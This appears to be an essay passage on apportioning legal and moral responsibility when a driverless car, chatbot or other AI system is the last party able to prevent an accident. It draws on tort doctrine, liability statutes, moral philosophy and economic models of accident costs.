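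Judges also consider that a car can do far more harm to a person than a person can usually do to a car. The appeal court in *Jackson* treated this danger as part of causation, while Lord Reed treated it as part of blame. He thought the classification should not affect the result, which is right as long as courts don't count the danger twice.

Lord Reed acknowledged the deeper difficulty that no common scale exists for the two kinds of fault. The driver broke a duty he owed to somebody else, while the girl failed to look after herself. In Lord Reed's words, "The court is not comparing like with like." He accepted that apportionment is rough, that judges prefer round numbers, and that an appeal court should step in only when a division falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. Lord Hodge agreed with all this but thought 70 per cent was within the range. The girl knew the danger, and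 the bus driver had previously warned her about running across the road.

Three courts gave three different answers, which is a reason to doubt the percentages. But the old rules also required judges and juries to decide who was at fault and who could have prevented the accident. A mistake under those rules could leave one side with the entire loss, while most mistakes under comparative fault are smaller.

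### Where the last chance still counts

Sometimes the victim is the last to act, as in *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, a case Lord Reed recalled. An employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and not to work under it until they had. They gave up trying to bring it down, and one of them went to work under the roof, which collapsed and killed him. Both men had been at fault up to then, but only he was at fault for going in. Although he had the last chance to avoid the danger, the House of Lords gave him 80 per cent of the responsibility rather than all of it, so the claim over his death was reduced by that share but did not fail.

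The last clear chance doctrine survives in the United States wherever contributory negligence does, according to Shouse Law Group's *What Is the Last Clear Chance Doctrine*. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018, updated June 2026) counts four such states and the District of Columbia. The legal information site LawInfo lists the states as Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia. In a dissent quoted in The Cochran Firm's *Maryland Contributory Negligence Laws*, the Maryland judge Glenn Harrell called contributory negligence a dinosaur that still roams the state.

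The District of Columbia has made an exception for pedestrians and cyclists, who lose their claims only if more than half of the fault is theirs. A pedestrian who is 40 per cent at fault can therefore have a claim in Washington, while in Virginia she would have to prove a last clear chance after the same accident.

### When one party cannot pay

AI accidents often involve more than one company, so courts also need a rule for what each defendant owes. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 per cent at fault, the company that operates the car 30 per cent, and the developer of the car's software 50 per cent. If her loss is $100,000, she is entitled to $80,000.

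Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The operator owes her $30,000 and the developer $50,000, so if the developer is bankrupt, she gets only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $80,000 from either company. If the operator pays it all, it can try to recover $50,000 from the developer, but if the developer has no money, the operator bears that loss.

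Supporters of joint and several liability argue that each company's fault was a cause of the whole injury, and that a pedestrian with 20 per cent of the fault should not bear 70 per cent of the loss because another party went bankrupt. The argument against it is clearest when a defendant's share is tiny. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, give the example of a wealthy defendant with 1 per cent of the fault who may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole amount only if it bears most of the fault. The Restatement (Third) sets out five versions for different jurisdictions rather than settling the dispute.

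Even under comparative fault, joint and several liability can leave the last actor paying nearly all the damages. An AI company will often have more money than the person who created the danger, such as a drunk driver or a fraudster. But the company pays more than its share because it is solvent, and a wealthy first actor would be in the same position.

### A formula for responsibility

Two computer scientists, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposed a more exact way to measure causal contribution in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A party that was a cause of an outcome has a degree of responsibility of:

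1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on what that party did. If the outcome already depended on what that party did, k is 0 and the score is 1. A party that was not a cause scores 0.

For example, if a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six voters who backed the winner could have changed the result by switching sides, so each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

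When a careless pedestrian is hit by a car that could have stopped, either could have prevented the collision alone, so k is 0 and the score is 1 for both. The order in which they acted does not affect the scores, because the formula depends on who could have made a difference and not on when. The scores are also not shares of the loss, since they add up to 2. Splitting the loss equally whenever two scores match would give the same answer in *McCluskey* as in *Ehrari*.

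The scores depend partly on how someone chooses to divide up the participants. Suppose the car's detector and its brakes both fail, and it needed both to stop. Repairing only the detector would not have saved the pedestrian, so its maker has a k of 1 and scores 1/2, as does the maker of the brakes. She still scores 1. If one company makes both parts and is modeled as a single party, it also scores 1.

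Chockler and Halpern did not think this captured everything people mean by blame, so they defined a separate degree of blame. It is the average responsibility a party would have across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. A pedestrian who steps out thinking there is a 1 in 100 chance that this will cause a collision scores 0.01. A driver who is 95 per cent sure that his car will hit her unless he brakes, and does not brake, scores 0.95. Under this measure, acting last matters indirectly, because the later party usually knows more. The courts' two measures are similar in this respect, since knowledge affects blameworthiness more than it affects causation.

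### When the last actor cannot have a share

Comparative fault assumes that everyone assigned a percentage can pay damages or lose part of a claim, but an AI system can do neither. Suppose jurors are inclined to assign 30 per cent of the fault to a careless pedestrian, 40 per cent to the company and 30 per cent to the car's software. The judge then tells them that software is not a legal person and that the pedestrian's and company's shares must add up to 100 per cent.

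If the company takes on the software's 30 points of fault, the pedestrian receives $70,000 of a $100,000 loss. If she and the company split them in proportion to their existing shares, her fault rises to about 43 per cent and she receives about $57,000. If all the points go to her, she receives $40,000, or nothing in a state that bars recovery by victims with more than half of the fault. This is a practical worry, since Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often moved an AI system's share to the victim or the user.

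The company should usually take the software's share of responsibility, because it chose the software and put it on the road, and the pedestrian's conduct has not changed. Dividing that share proportionally would make sense if the software were like a patch of ice, which nobody is answerable for. In a negligence claim, the court still needs to find that the company was careless in building, testing or using the software.

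Products liability is another way to hold a company responsible, because it does not require carelessness. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the Supreme Court of California extended comparative fault principles to these claims. A jury can therefore assign a share of the responsibility to a defect, and the manufacturer pays that share. If the software was not defective and nobody was careless, no company owes a share, and the pedestrian bears her own loss.

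Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies that deploy generative AI without reasonable care. If a court assigned the AI's share of fault to a user with no money, the victim could then collect that share from the company. This would not help her if the court assigned the share to her, since courts subtract a victim's own share from her damages first.

### Colorado and the European Union

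Legislators have begun writing rules for dividing responsibility among the people and companies involved with an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and does not cover accidents.

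Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because a vendor's software ranked her low for a discriminatory reason. The employer had the last chance to notice, but it is not automatically liable for everything. The vendor can also be liable if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. After a rejection, the employer must offer, where commercially reasonable, a review by a trained person who does not simply default to the software's answer. An employer that wasted this chance to correct the mistake would presumably bear more of the fault, though the statute gives no percentages.

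The statute also voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other, with an exception for developers whose software was misused. It creates no new joint and several liability. Its future is uncertain because the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

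The European Union has taken a different approach to defective products, which now include software. Under Article 13 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate it. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that pays can seek contribution from the others under national law.

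The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date a day earlier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Baird (2026) counted only three that had done so.

Suppose a test car with defective braking software and an inattentive safety driver hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. Under the European rule, the manufacturer owes her full compensation, even if the safety driver had the last chance to brake. The rule protects her from arguments about who acted last, but only after she has proved the defect. In Colorado's discrimination cases, by contrast, a court would compare the two companies' faults.

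That may be easier when a product exists to act last. When European courts decide whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective, they must consider whether it failed to do so. An automatic emergency brake is such a product, and its manufacturer could hardly defend itself by arguing that someone else created the emergency.

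## The case that greater ability to prevent harm creates a greater duty

One tradition in moral philosophy holds that a person can have a duty to prevent a harm simply because they can do so with little sacrifice, even if they did not create the danger, promise to help or act carelessly. If that is right, a party that gets better at preventing harm also takes on more duties. This matters for companies whose machines react faster than people do, such as makers of automatic emergency brakes, which are designed to stop accidents that someone else has started.

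### From "can" to "must"

In 1971 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay, published in 1972, about famine and the duties of people in rich countries. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* states the essay's central principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we morally ought to do it. Singer gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by can wade in and pull the child out, getting only their clothes muddy, and almost everybody agrees that the passer-by must do so.

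Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires help only when the helper would give up nothing morally significant. The *Study Guide* to the essay sets out the argument as a series of premises and uses this weaker version. The same steps work for a car and a careless pedestrian:

1. It is very bad for a car to run somebody over.
2. This car can avoid doing so by braking.
3. Braking costs the passengers a few seconds, which is not morally significant.
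4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it.

The car therefore ought to brake. If a car cannot have moral duties, the company behind it ought to make sure it brakes. Most people would accept the first three premises as facts. The fourth links ability to duty and applies regardless of who created the danger, so it makes no difference that the pedestrian was looking at her phone.

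Singer's two versions differ when braking would cause serious harm. Suppose a hard stop would save the pedestrian's life but break a passenger's wrist. The weaker version does not require the stop, because a broken wrist is morally significant, but the stronger version does, because a broken wrist is not comparable to a death. Nearly everyone would want the car to stop, which favours the stronger version here, although that version would also require well-off people to give away most of their income.

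Many philosophers reject the fourth premise as a general truth, because they think allowing a harm is less serious than doing one. Even if the premise is true, the argument gives no weight to acting last in itself. According to Cliffipedia's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer drew no distinction between being the only person who could help and being one among millions. A stranger on the pavement who could shout a warning therefore has a duty, as does the driver. Acting last matters only because it removes doubt about whether someone else will help. While five people could still help, each can hope that another will, but once four of them have lost the chance, the fifth knows that the outcome depends on him.

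Singer's principle also produces a duty that a person either has or lacks. Greater ability does not make that duty stronger, so this section's claim needs a principle under which duty comes in degrees.

### Depending on one person

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we have special duties to our families, friends and clients because they are vulnerable to our choices, not because of our ties to them, as people usually think. He added that strangers can be vulnerable to our choices too. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay about the book, Goodin holds that the more a person's interests depend on what another party does, the greater that party's responsibility to protect them.

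Goodin meant vulnerability to a particular agent and a particular threat, and he included vulnerability to neglect as well as to attack. A struggling swimmer is vulnerable to the current and also to the lifeguard, who can save him or leave him. Goodin wrote that the victim's need is only part of what creates the duty, and that the crucial factor is "your special ability to help". *The Vulnerability Principle* gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The responsibility falls more heavily on a nurse or someone trained in resuscitation than on a philosopher who doesn't know what to do.

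This is the closest moral philosophy comes to a theory of the last actor. As other possible rescuers drop out, the victim depends more on whoever remains. The pedestrian who has just stepped out 24 m ahead of a car depends on its driver in a way she did not ten seconds earlier.

The essay adds that a person must be under real threat. Five people standing on a trolley track who can step aside are not specially vulnerable, while an unconscious person lying across the track is. American courts similarly distinguished helpless victims from inattentive ones. The inattentive pedestrian is a hard case for Goodin's principle too, because she could save herself by looking up but is not going to.

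One objection to the principle is that careless people can impose duties on others by getting into danger. Goodin (2009), *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare*, responds by separating who is to blame from who has the task of helping. In his example, a reckless driver causes a crash that injures himself and an innocent driver, and both arrive at a small hospital with one operating theatre. Goodin would perhaps let the doctor treat the innocent driver first if their injuries are identical, but he thinks the reckless driver should go first if his injuries are much worse.

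"Blame-responsibility" is backward-looking and falls on the reckless driver, who brought the situation about. The doctor has "task-responsibility", the forward-looking duty to put it right, because nobody else can. A last actor can therefore have the whole task even when the first actor has all the blame. This reasoning doesn't require the doctor to pay for the operation.

A doctor who refused to operate would become blameworthy herself. In Goodin (1995), *Government house utilitarianism*, a weak swimmer is drowning at the same distance from two lifeguards, and neither goes in. Goodin holds each lifeguard fully to blame, so their responsibility adds up to 200 percent rather than 100. By the same reasoning, a company at fault for its car's failure to brake is no less to blame because the pedestrian was also at fault. Like Chockler and Halpern's scores, blame of this kind does not determine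 each party's share of a loss.

Goodin thinks that people come to have a task largely because of their ability to do it. Some are well placed to act or to know when action is necessary, and some have the right resources. He also allows for backup responsibilities, like those of godparents, who step in only when the parents fail. Much safety technology has a backup role of this kind.

However, one of Goodin's examples suggests that responsibility doesn't depend on ability alone. A neglected child dies. The neighbours watched the neglect for months and could easily have reported it. An official health visitor should have called at the house and did not. Goodin thinks most people would hold the health visitor more responsible because checking on children was the visitor's job, even though the neighbours' silence was more likely to lead to the child's death. Ability is a good reason to give somebody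 a job, but once people have jobs, blame depends mostly on whose job it was to act. The maker of an emergency brake has taken on a job like the health visitor's. A chatbot company that never undertook to look out for users in danger is more like the neighbours, who on Goodin's account still bear some responsibility.

Goodin's idea of what a responsibility involves also suits companies well. A person responsible for feeding a dog need not fill the bowl themselves, but must make sure there is some arrangement, check from time to time that it works, and replace it if it stops working. That person is not excused from this if the dog happens to find food on its own. A car company with a responsibility to protect pedestrians would likewise have to keep checking its braking software after its cars were on the road, even if no car had yet hit anybody.

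### The strongest swimmer

Goodin's principle leaves open who should help when several parties could. David Miller took up this question in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). One answer he examined was the capacity principle, which assigns responsibility for fixing a bad situation to each agent according to its capacity to do so. If a child is drowning off a beach, the principle seems to make the strongest swimmer responsible for the rescue.

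Miller thought the principle conflated how effective a rescuer would be with how great a burden the rescue would place on them. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, quotes Miller's example of a strong swimmer who is also fearful, so that a rescue would cause him considerable distress. If he is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer but would suffer far more, it is not obvious that he should be the one to go. Judging whose capacity is greater therefore requires weighing effectiveness against burden.

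Ballivian disagrees. He thinks capacity is just ability and opportunity. Suppose two people would reach a drowning child equally fast, but one is wearing work clothes that the water will ruin and the other is in a swimsuit. Ballivian's intuition is that they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations. On his view, fear would matter only if it made a rescuer freeze and so lowered the chance of saving the child.

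The claim about capacity is reasonable, but the claim about obligations is hard to accept once helping becomes more burdensome. If the swimmer in work clothes would also lose a finger, the other swimmer should plainly go. Singer's argument already puts ability and burden in separate premises, which seems tidier, but the burden has to be counted either way. For example, the chatbot company whose 1,000 users each had a 2 per cent risk score could reach the 20 or so in danger by calling the emergency services about everyone, but about 980 of the calls would be needless.

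Miller's other objection is that the principle assigns responsibility only by who can help now and ignores how the situation arose. If the man who pushed the child into the sea is standing next to a better swimmer, the better swimmer should go in. Afterwards, though, the man who pushed the child surely owes the child something, and arguably owes the rescuer a new set of clothes. A rule based on capacity alone can't account for either obligation.

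For these reasons Miller treated capacity as one consideration among several. In a thesis on his later book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Dzah lists six: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit. A company running driverless taxis is connected to an injured pedestrian by more than capacity. It helped cause the injury by putting the car on the road, and it profits from the rides. The careless pedestrian also has causal and moral responsibility.

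In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's approach can excuse those who did the damage. Miller wrote about states, and on his theory a state that is causally and morally responsible for suffering elsewhere might have no duty to remedy it if others have stronger connections of other kinds. This is a real weakness, because a list of considerations without fixed weights can justify assigning the duty to almost anyone, and a company's lawyers would use it to argue that the duty belongs to someone else.

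### What machines are better at

Several features of AI systems seem to make the argument from ability stronger. The most obvious is constant attention. A human driver has to make an effort to keep watching the road, and sometimes fails. Software does not get tired or pick up a phone, so it can watch without effort. Because it also reacts faster, software can have a last chance to prevent harm when a human driver would have none. Wide sensing is relevant to Goodin's point about being well placed to know. Many driverless cars carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and can cover every direction at once.

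The fourth feature has no real human equivalent. A company can correct its software once and send the correction to every car it runs, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. This spreads the cost of a precaution over the whole fleet, though a mistake in the software also reaches every car.

These features also weaken a standard complaint about Singer's principle, that it is too demanding. There is always another child to save, and a person who never stopped would have no life of their own. In defending utilitarian public policy, Goodin replies that societies have no minds and so no limit on what they can psychologically bear. Cars have no minds either, so the same reply applies to them. But Goodin concedes that demands on a society eventually fall on the people in it. Demands on a car similarly fall on its passengers, its buyers and anyone stuck behind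 it.

Eric Talley's *Automatorts* (2019) builds the advantage into an economic model of accidents between driverless cars and people. In the model, software always avoids the accident in situations its designers anticipated, and the cost of taking care at that moment is effectively zero. The company bears the cost earlier, when it designs the software for a wider or narrower range of situations. Outside that range, the software becomes erratic, whereas a person can usually work out what to do.

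Talley pictured software that follows rules written in advance. That description doesn't fit newer systems that learn to drive from large amounts of data, but they too can fail in situations unlike those they learned from. A duty in proportion to ability would therefore be heavier in everyday traffic than in unusual conditions, such as a junction that a film crew has covered in artificial snow.

Companies also partly choose how able their systems are to prevent harm. Talley notes that the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had one lidar unit, while the company's earlier test vehicles had seven, and that this narrowed the system's vertical field of view. A duty that depended only on the ability a company has would reward such cuts, much as the last clear chance doctrine rewarded the streetcar company with no working brakes. The argument works better if it counts the ability a company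 could have had at reasonable cost.

### The cheapest precaution

Economists reach a similar position without any premise about moral duty. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent it at the lowest cost. That party can then choose whichever costs less, the precaution or the accident. William Landes and Richard Posner went further and argued that the law could largely do without the idea of causation, since it should treat the party who could have avoided an injury more cheaply as the cause.

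The cheapest cost avoider need not be the last actor. Suppose a pedestrian, the first actor, is about to step in front of a car, which would cause harm worth 100. She can prevent the harm by waiting a moment at the kerb, a burden of 2. If she doesn't wait, the car, as the last actor, can still prevent it by braking hard, but this carries a burden of 10 because the passengers suffer and the car behind may run into it. The best result is for the pedestrian to wait.

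Suppose the first actor could prevent a harm of 100 by spending 2, and the last actor could prevent it by spending 10. If the last actor is liable for the whole harm, it will spend 10 to avoid paying 100. The first actor can predict this, so she doesn't spend the 2. The harm is still prevented, but at a cost of 10 instead of 2.

If the last actor bears none of the loss, the first actor faces the full 100 and has a strong reason to spend 2 on preventing the harm. She may still fail to, because people forget and misjudge things whatever their incentives. If she does, the last actor has no financial reason to spend 10, and the harm occurs.

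Which rule is worse depends on how often people slip. If a share *e* of first actors slip by mistake, the average cost when the last actor bears nothing is:

2 × (1 − *e*) + 100 × *e* = 2 + 98*e*

When the last actor bears everything, the cost is always 10. The two costs are equal when *e* is 8/98, or about 8 per cent. Making the last actor pay is cheaper only if slips are more frequent than that.

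The economist Donald Wittman proposed a way out of this choice in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981). He treated last clear chance as one of a family of legal rules about parties who act in turn, along with mitigation of damages, under which an injured person should take reasonable steps to limit the loss. He would charge the first actor for the precaution that her conduct forces on the last actor. In the example, a first actor who steps out owes 10. Waiting costs her only 2, so she waits. If she slips, the last actor still brakes, because otherwise it has to pay for the harm. The average cost becomes 2 × (1 − *e*) + 10 × *e*, or 2 + 8*e*.

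| Average cost per encounter | No mistaken slips | 5% slip | 20% slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor bears the whole harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Last actor bears nothing | 2 | 6.9 | 21.6 |
| First actor pays for the later precaution | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

She owes 10, the cost of the stop she made necessary, whether or not the car brakes. If the car fails to brake and hits her, she recovers 90, which is her loss of 100 minus that 10. The company therefore has a strong reason to make the car brake, and she is 10 worse off in either case.

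Comparative fault does no better here than last clear chance. Suppose a court would put 60 per cent of the loss on the last actor. The last actor will brake, because braking costs 10 and an accident would cost him 60. There is then no loss to divide, and the first actor has again saved her 2 at somebody else's expense. The same is true of any share above 10 per cent. Dividing the loss therefore doesn't discourage people from relying on others to prevent accidents, though it seems fairer once an accident has happened.

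Wittman's charge is elegant but hard to collect. Tort law lets people sue over injuries, but generally not over the money and trouble they spent avoiding one. Most near misses also leave no record. A fine for stepping into traffic is a rough substitute. If the police catch one person in 20, a fine of 200 has an expected cost of 10, and any fine over 40 is enough to make waiting, at a cost of 2, the better choice. Driverless cars film everything around them, so they could make getting caught much more likely, but many people would not want every passing taxi to record evidence against them.

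The law has not settled on Wittman's answer or any other. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (2025) finds that American doctrines about successive wrongs often conflict seriously. When one person negligently enables another's later wrong, both are responsible for the injury, but under the doctrine of avoidable consequences only one wrongdoer is.

Steven Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, studied cases where the victim acts first and cases where the injurer does. His main result is that liability rules make both parties act optimally provided that the rules lead the second party to act optimally if, and only if, the first party did. In the example, the "only if" means that the last actor does not brake for a first actor who failed to wait. Knowing this, the first actor waits, so in the model the threat is never carried out and does no harm. Real people make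 mistakes, though, and then carrying out the threat means accepting a harm of 100 to save 10. No company could defend a car that let careless pedestrians die to deter others.

The result changes if the last actor's precaution becomes cheap. Suppose it costs 100,000, on the same scale, to develop car software that handles the situation smoothly, and each stop then costs almost nothing. The precaution costs 10 per encounter over 10,000 encounters, but only 1 over 100,000, which is less than the first actor's 2. The machine is then the cheapest cost avoider. Wittman's charge would fall to 1, so the pedestrian would step out, and she would be right to, because relying on the machine lowers the total cost.

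That holds only if the machine is reliable. If it fails to stop in a fraction *f* of encounters, relying on it costs 1 + 100*f*, which is less than 2 only when *f* is below 1 per cent. A machine that fails 3 times in 100 brings the cost to 4, so the pedestrian should wait at the kerb.

### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

The main practical objection to a heavier duty for machines, found in the sequential models, is that people take less care when machines are careful. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball applied this objection to crossings by treating a pedestrian and a driver as players in a game of chicken, in which each would like to go first and neither wants a collision. The pedestrian stays on the kerb because she cannot be sure that a human driver is paying attention or is willing to stop.

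Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting and would lose 1,000 by being hit. She gains by stepping out if the chance of a collision is less than 1 in 1,000. She therefore waits if human drivers would hit her 1 time in 100, but steps out if a driverless car would hit her 1 time in 10,000. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around driverless cars, and that this could slow the cars so much in cities that it hampered their adoption. He also saw a possible benefit, since it might help to bring about neighbourhoods designed for walking.

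Compensation has almost no effect on the pedestrian's decision. She steps out because she expects the car to stop, and she would do so even if the law gave careless victims nothing. Reducing her damages would therefore not deter her, but a fine might. If she has judged the car correctly, she is not being reckless, and her decision delays the passengers. She is in danger if she is wrong, perhaps because the car has a human driver or, in a rare case, its software fails.

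Talley's model concerns the law's part in the problem. It starts with the total cost of an encounter:

total cost = *p* × *H* + cost of the injurer's care + cost of the victim's care

Here *H* is the harm and *p* is the chance that it happens, which falls as either the injurer or the victim takes more care. Each should add care until a little more would cost as much as the expected harm it prevents. If injurers never pay damages, they take no care. If they always pay, regardless of what the victim did, the victim is in effect fully insured and takes none. Fault-based rules avoid both results because a party can escape liability by taking the care the law requires, and it is in their interest to do so.

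Talley found that this still holds for driverless cars, with some adjustments. In his view it is "virtually incoherent" to ask whether an algorithm took due care in the moment, so the law has to examine how the company designed it. Ordinary negligence can lead both sides to take efficient care. So can strict liability, under which the company pays without proof of fault, if the company has a defence when the victim was careless. Without that defence, strict liability leads people to take too little care. Talley names Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and South Carolina as states that have refused to apply their usual rules on victims' fault to claims about defective products.

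In Talley's model, the care expected of a pedestrian could also rise or fall when she can tell that a car is driverless. She might reasonably take less care where the software is dependable and more where it is likely to make mistakes. In 2019, people could recognize driverless cars by the spinning lidar on the roof, but Talley expected manufacturers to build the equipment into the body, which would make it harder for anyone to identify these cars and take advantage of them.

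A careless pedestrian can also raise the cost of care for the car, since a sudden stop is more costly than a gentle one. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* extends the standard model to cases like this. When the victim's care affects the injurer's costs, most of the usual fault-based rules no longer produce the best result. Under ordinary negligence, for example, a careful company owes nothing and the victim bears her own injuries, but she has no reason to consider the costs her conduct imposes on the company. Wittman's charge would give her one.

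These conclusions all rest on assumptions about how people behave, which may be wrong. Talley called it "plausible" that people would try to outsmart driverless cars, but he cited news reports of Arizonans attacking the cars with rocks and knives, which are evidence of hostility, not of pedestrians relying on the brakes. Even full compensation doesn't undo a broken leg, so the prospect of damages probably makes fewer people careless than the model implies.

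For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume made to look like an empty car seat and recorded 67 people's encounters with the seemingly driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. This is some evidence that people won't immediately start crossing boldly in front of driverless cars, but these pedestrians were meeting such a car for the first time. Millard-Ball's prediction is about what pedestrians do after they have seen hundreds of these cars stop. To test it, researchers would need to compare the same crossings before and after driverless cars became common, and to count injuries as well as bold crossings.

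Until there is such evidence, the objection supports fines and well-designed crossings better than it supports a lighter duty on the machine. In Goodin's hospital example, the doctor might let the reckless driver suffer a little longer in the hope of teaching him to drive more carefully. Goodin would want "strong empirical evidence" that this would work before anyone tried it. A company that made its cars slower to brake for careless pedestrians, to keep pedestrians careful, would need at least as much evidence.

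## The case against a special duty for the last actor

Opponents of a special duty for the last actor argue that being able to stop a harm does not by itself make anyone responsible for stopping it, since who acts last is often a matter of chance. They think a party must also have some other connection to the danger, such as having caused it or agreed to guard against it.

### The neighbour's windmill

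Under the common law, a stranger need not rescue anyone. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Co.* (1898), an eight-year-old boy wandered into a New Hampshire mill and crushed his hand in a machine. An overseer had told him to leave, but the boy did not understand English. The state's Supreme Court rejected his claim. Its chief justice imagined a man who sees his neighbour's two-year-old close to the machinery of a windmill and could easily pull the child away, but does not. The judge wrote that the man may be a moral monster but owes no damages, because he and the child are strangers.

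Thirty years later, in *Osterlind v. Hill* (1928), a Massachusetts court considered a case against a man who had rented a canoe to a drunken customer. The canoe overturned, and the customer clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help, before he drowned. According to the complaint, the owner heard the shouts and ignored them. The court held that he had broken no legal duty.

Under Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, realising that someone else needs one's help does not by itself create a duty to give it. This closely fits the situation of a last actor, and the rule applies even when the danger is great and helping would take little effort.

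Defenders of the rule that no one has a general legal duty to rescue a stranger appeal mainly to liberty. Richard Epstein argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that a court that could compel an easy rescue would have no principled place to stop. If a man must spend a few dollars' worth of effort to save a drowning stranger, it is hard to see why he need not send the same few dollars to save a starving one. Another common defence is that when a hundred people watch a swimmer drown, a court has no good way to choose whom to hold liable. A duty limited to the last actor would avoid this second problem, since only one possible rescuer would remain, but it would not answer Epstein's objection.

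Ernest Weinrib argued in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980) that the law could require easy rescues in emergencies without requiring charity in general. Several legal systems do require such rescues. Germany and France punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could have done so safely, and Vermont fines them up to $100. These laws show that a limited duty is workable, but they impose it on everyone who could safely help, with no special duty for whoever could help last.

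The common-law rule that strangers have no duty to rescue protects fewer AI companies than it might seem to. A company that puts a driverless taxi on the road creates part of the danger to the people the taxi might hit, so it is not a stranger to them. Whether a chatbot's maker is a stranger to its users depends on whether courts find a special relationship between them. The rule applies most clearly when a machine merely passes someone in danger. Suppose a driverless taxi's cameras record a cyclist lying unconscious in a ditch after a fall that had nothing to do with the taxi. Even if the company is the only party with that information, it generally has no duty under the rule to call an ambulance.

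### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers have tried to explain why a decent legal system might treat a failure to rescue so differently from an injury. Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1985) compares two rescue parties, each hurrying to save five people. One party has to leave a sixth person to die elsewhere because it cannot reach everybody. The other can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Either choice saves five people and leaves one dead, but most people think only the first is permissible.

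Foot's explanation was that the first party allows a death, whereas the second starts the sequence of events that causes one. People have a right that others not interfere with them and a separate, usually weaker, claim to others' help. Harming someone therefore requires much more justification than not saving them.

James Rachels had attacked this distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls under the water, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. The example shows that letting someone die can be as wicked as killing, but not that it always is, and Foot's example of the rescuers suggests that it is not.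 Still, anyone who could save a life by pressing a brake pedal, and has no reason not to, is in a position much closer to Jones's than to the rescuers'.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is harder to apply when a machine is already moving. Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), imagined a train on automatic control that is taking rescuers to five people in danger. A man is trapped on the track ahead. The person in the cab could brake but lets the train run on, because stopping would end the rescue. Quinn counted this as doing harm, even though the person does nothing. The person controls the train, and it runs the man over because the person wants it to keep going.

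A driverless taxi resembles Quinn's train. It moves because its operator wants it to carry a passenger somewhere, so if it runs over a pedestrian it could have avoided, the operator cannot plausibly call this a failure to rescue. Quinn's person knows about the man on the track, while a taxi company usually learns of the pedestrian afterwards, but the company has still chosen to set a heavy object moving among people. By contrast, if an automatic emergency brake fails to engage in a car that a human is driving, its maker has at most allowed a collision, and any responsibility must come from having sold a device meant to prevent one.

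Fiona Woollard defends the distinction in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) by asking what makes a person's body and belongings truly theirs. Other people must not be free to damage them, which supports a strong rule against doing harm. The person also must not have to give them up whenever someone else needs them, which supports a permission to allow some harms. Woollard limits this permission by accepting a duty to help when the need is great and the sacrifice is small.

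Woollard's argument is about protecting people, so it applies to a machine only when the machine's rescues would burden someone, such as passengers who would be delayed, chatbot users who would lose privacy, or the company's owners. A company that relies on the argument should have to say whose interest is at stake and how much a rescue would burden that person.

### When somebody else chooses the harm

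In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that when lawyers and ordinary people trace a harm back to its cause, they normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act that exploits the situation. If a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and a breeze spreads the fire to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused the forest fire.

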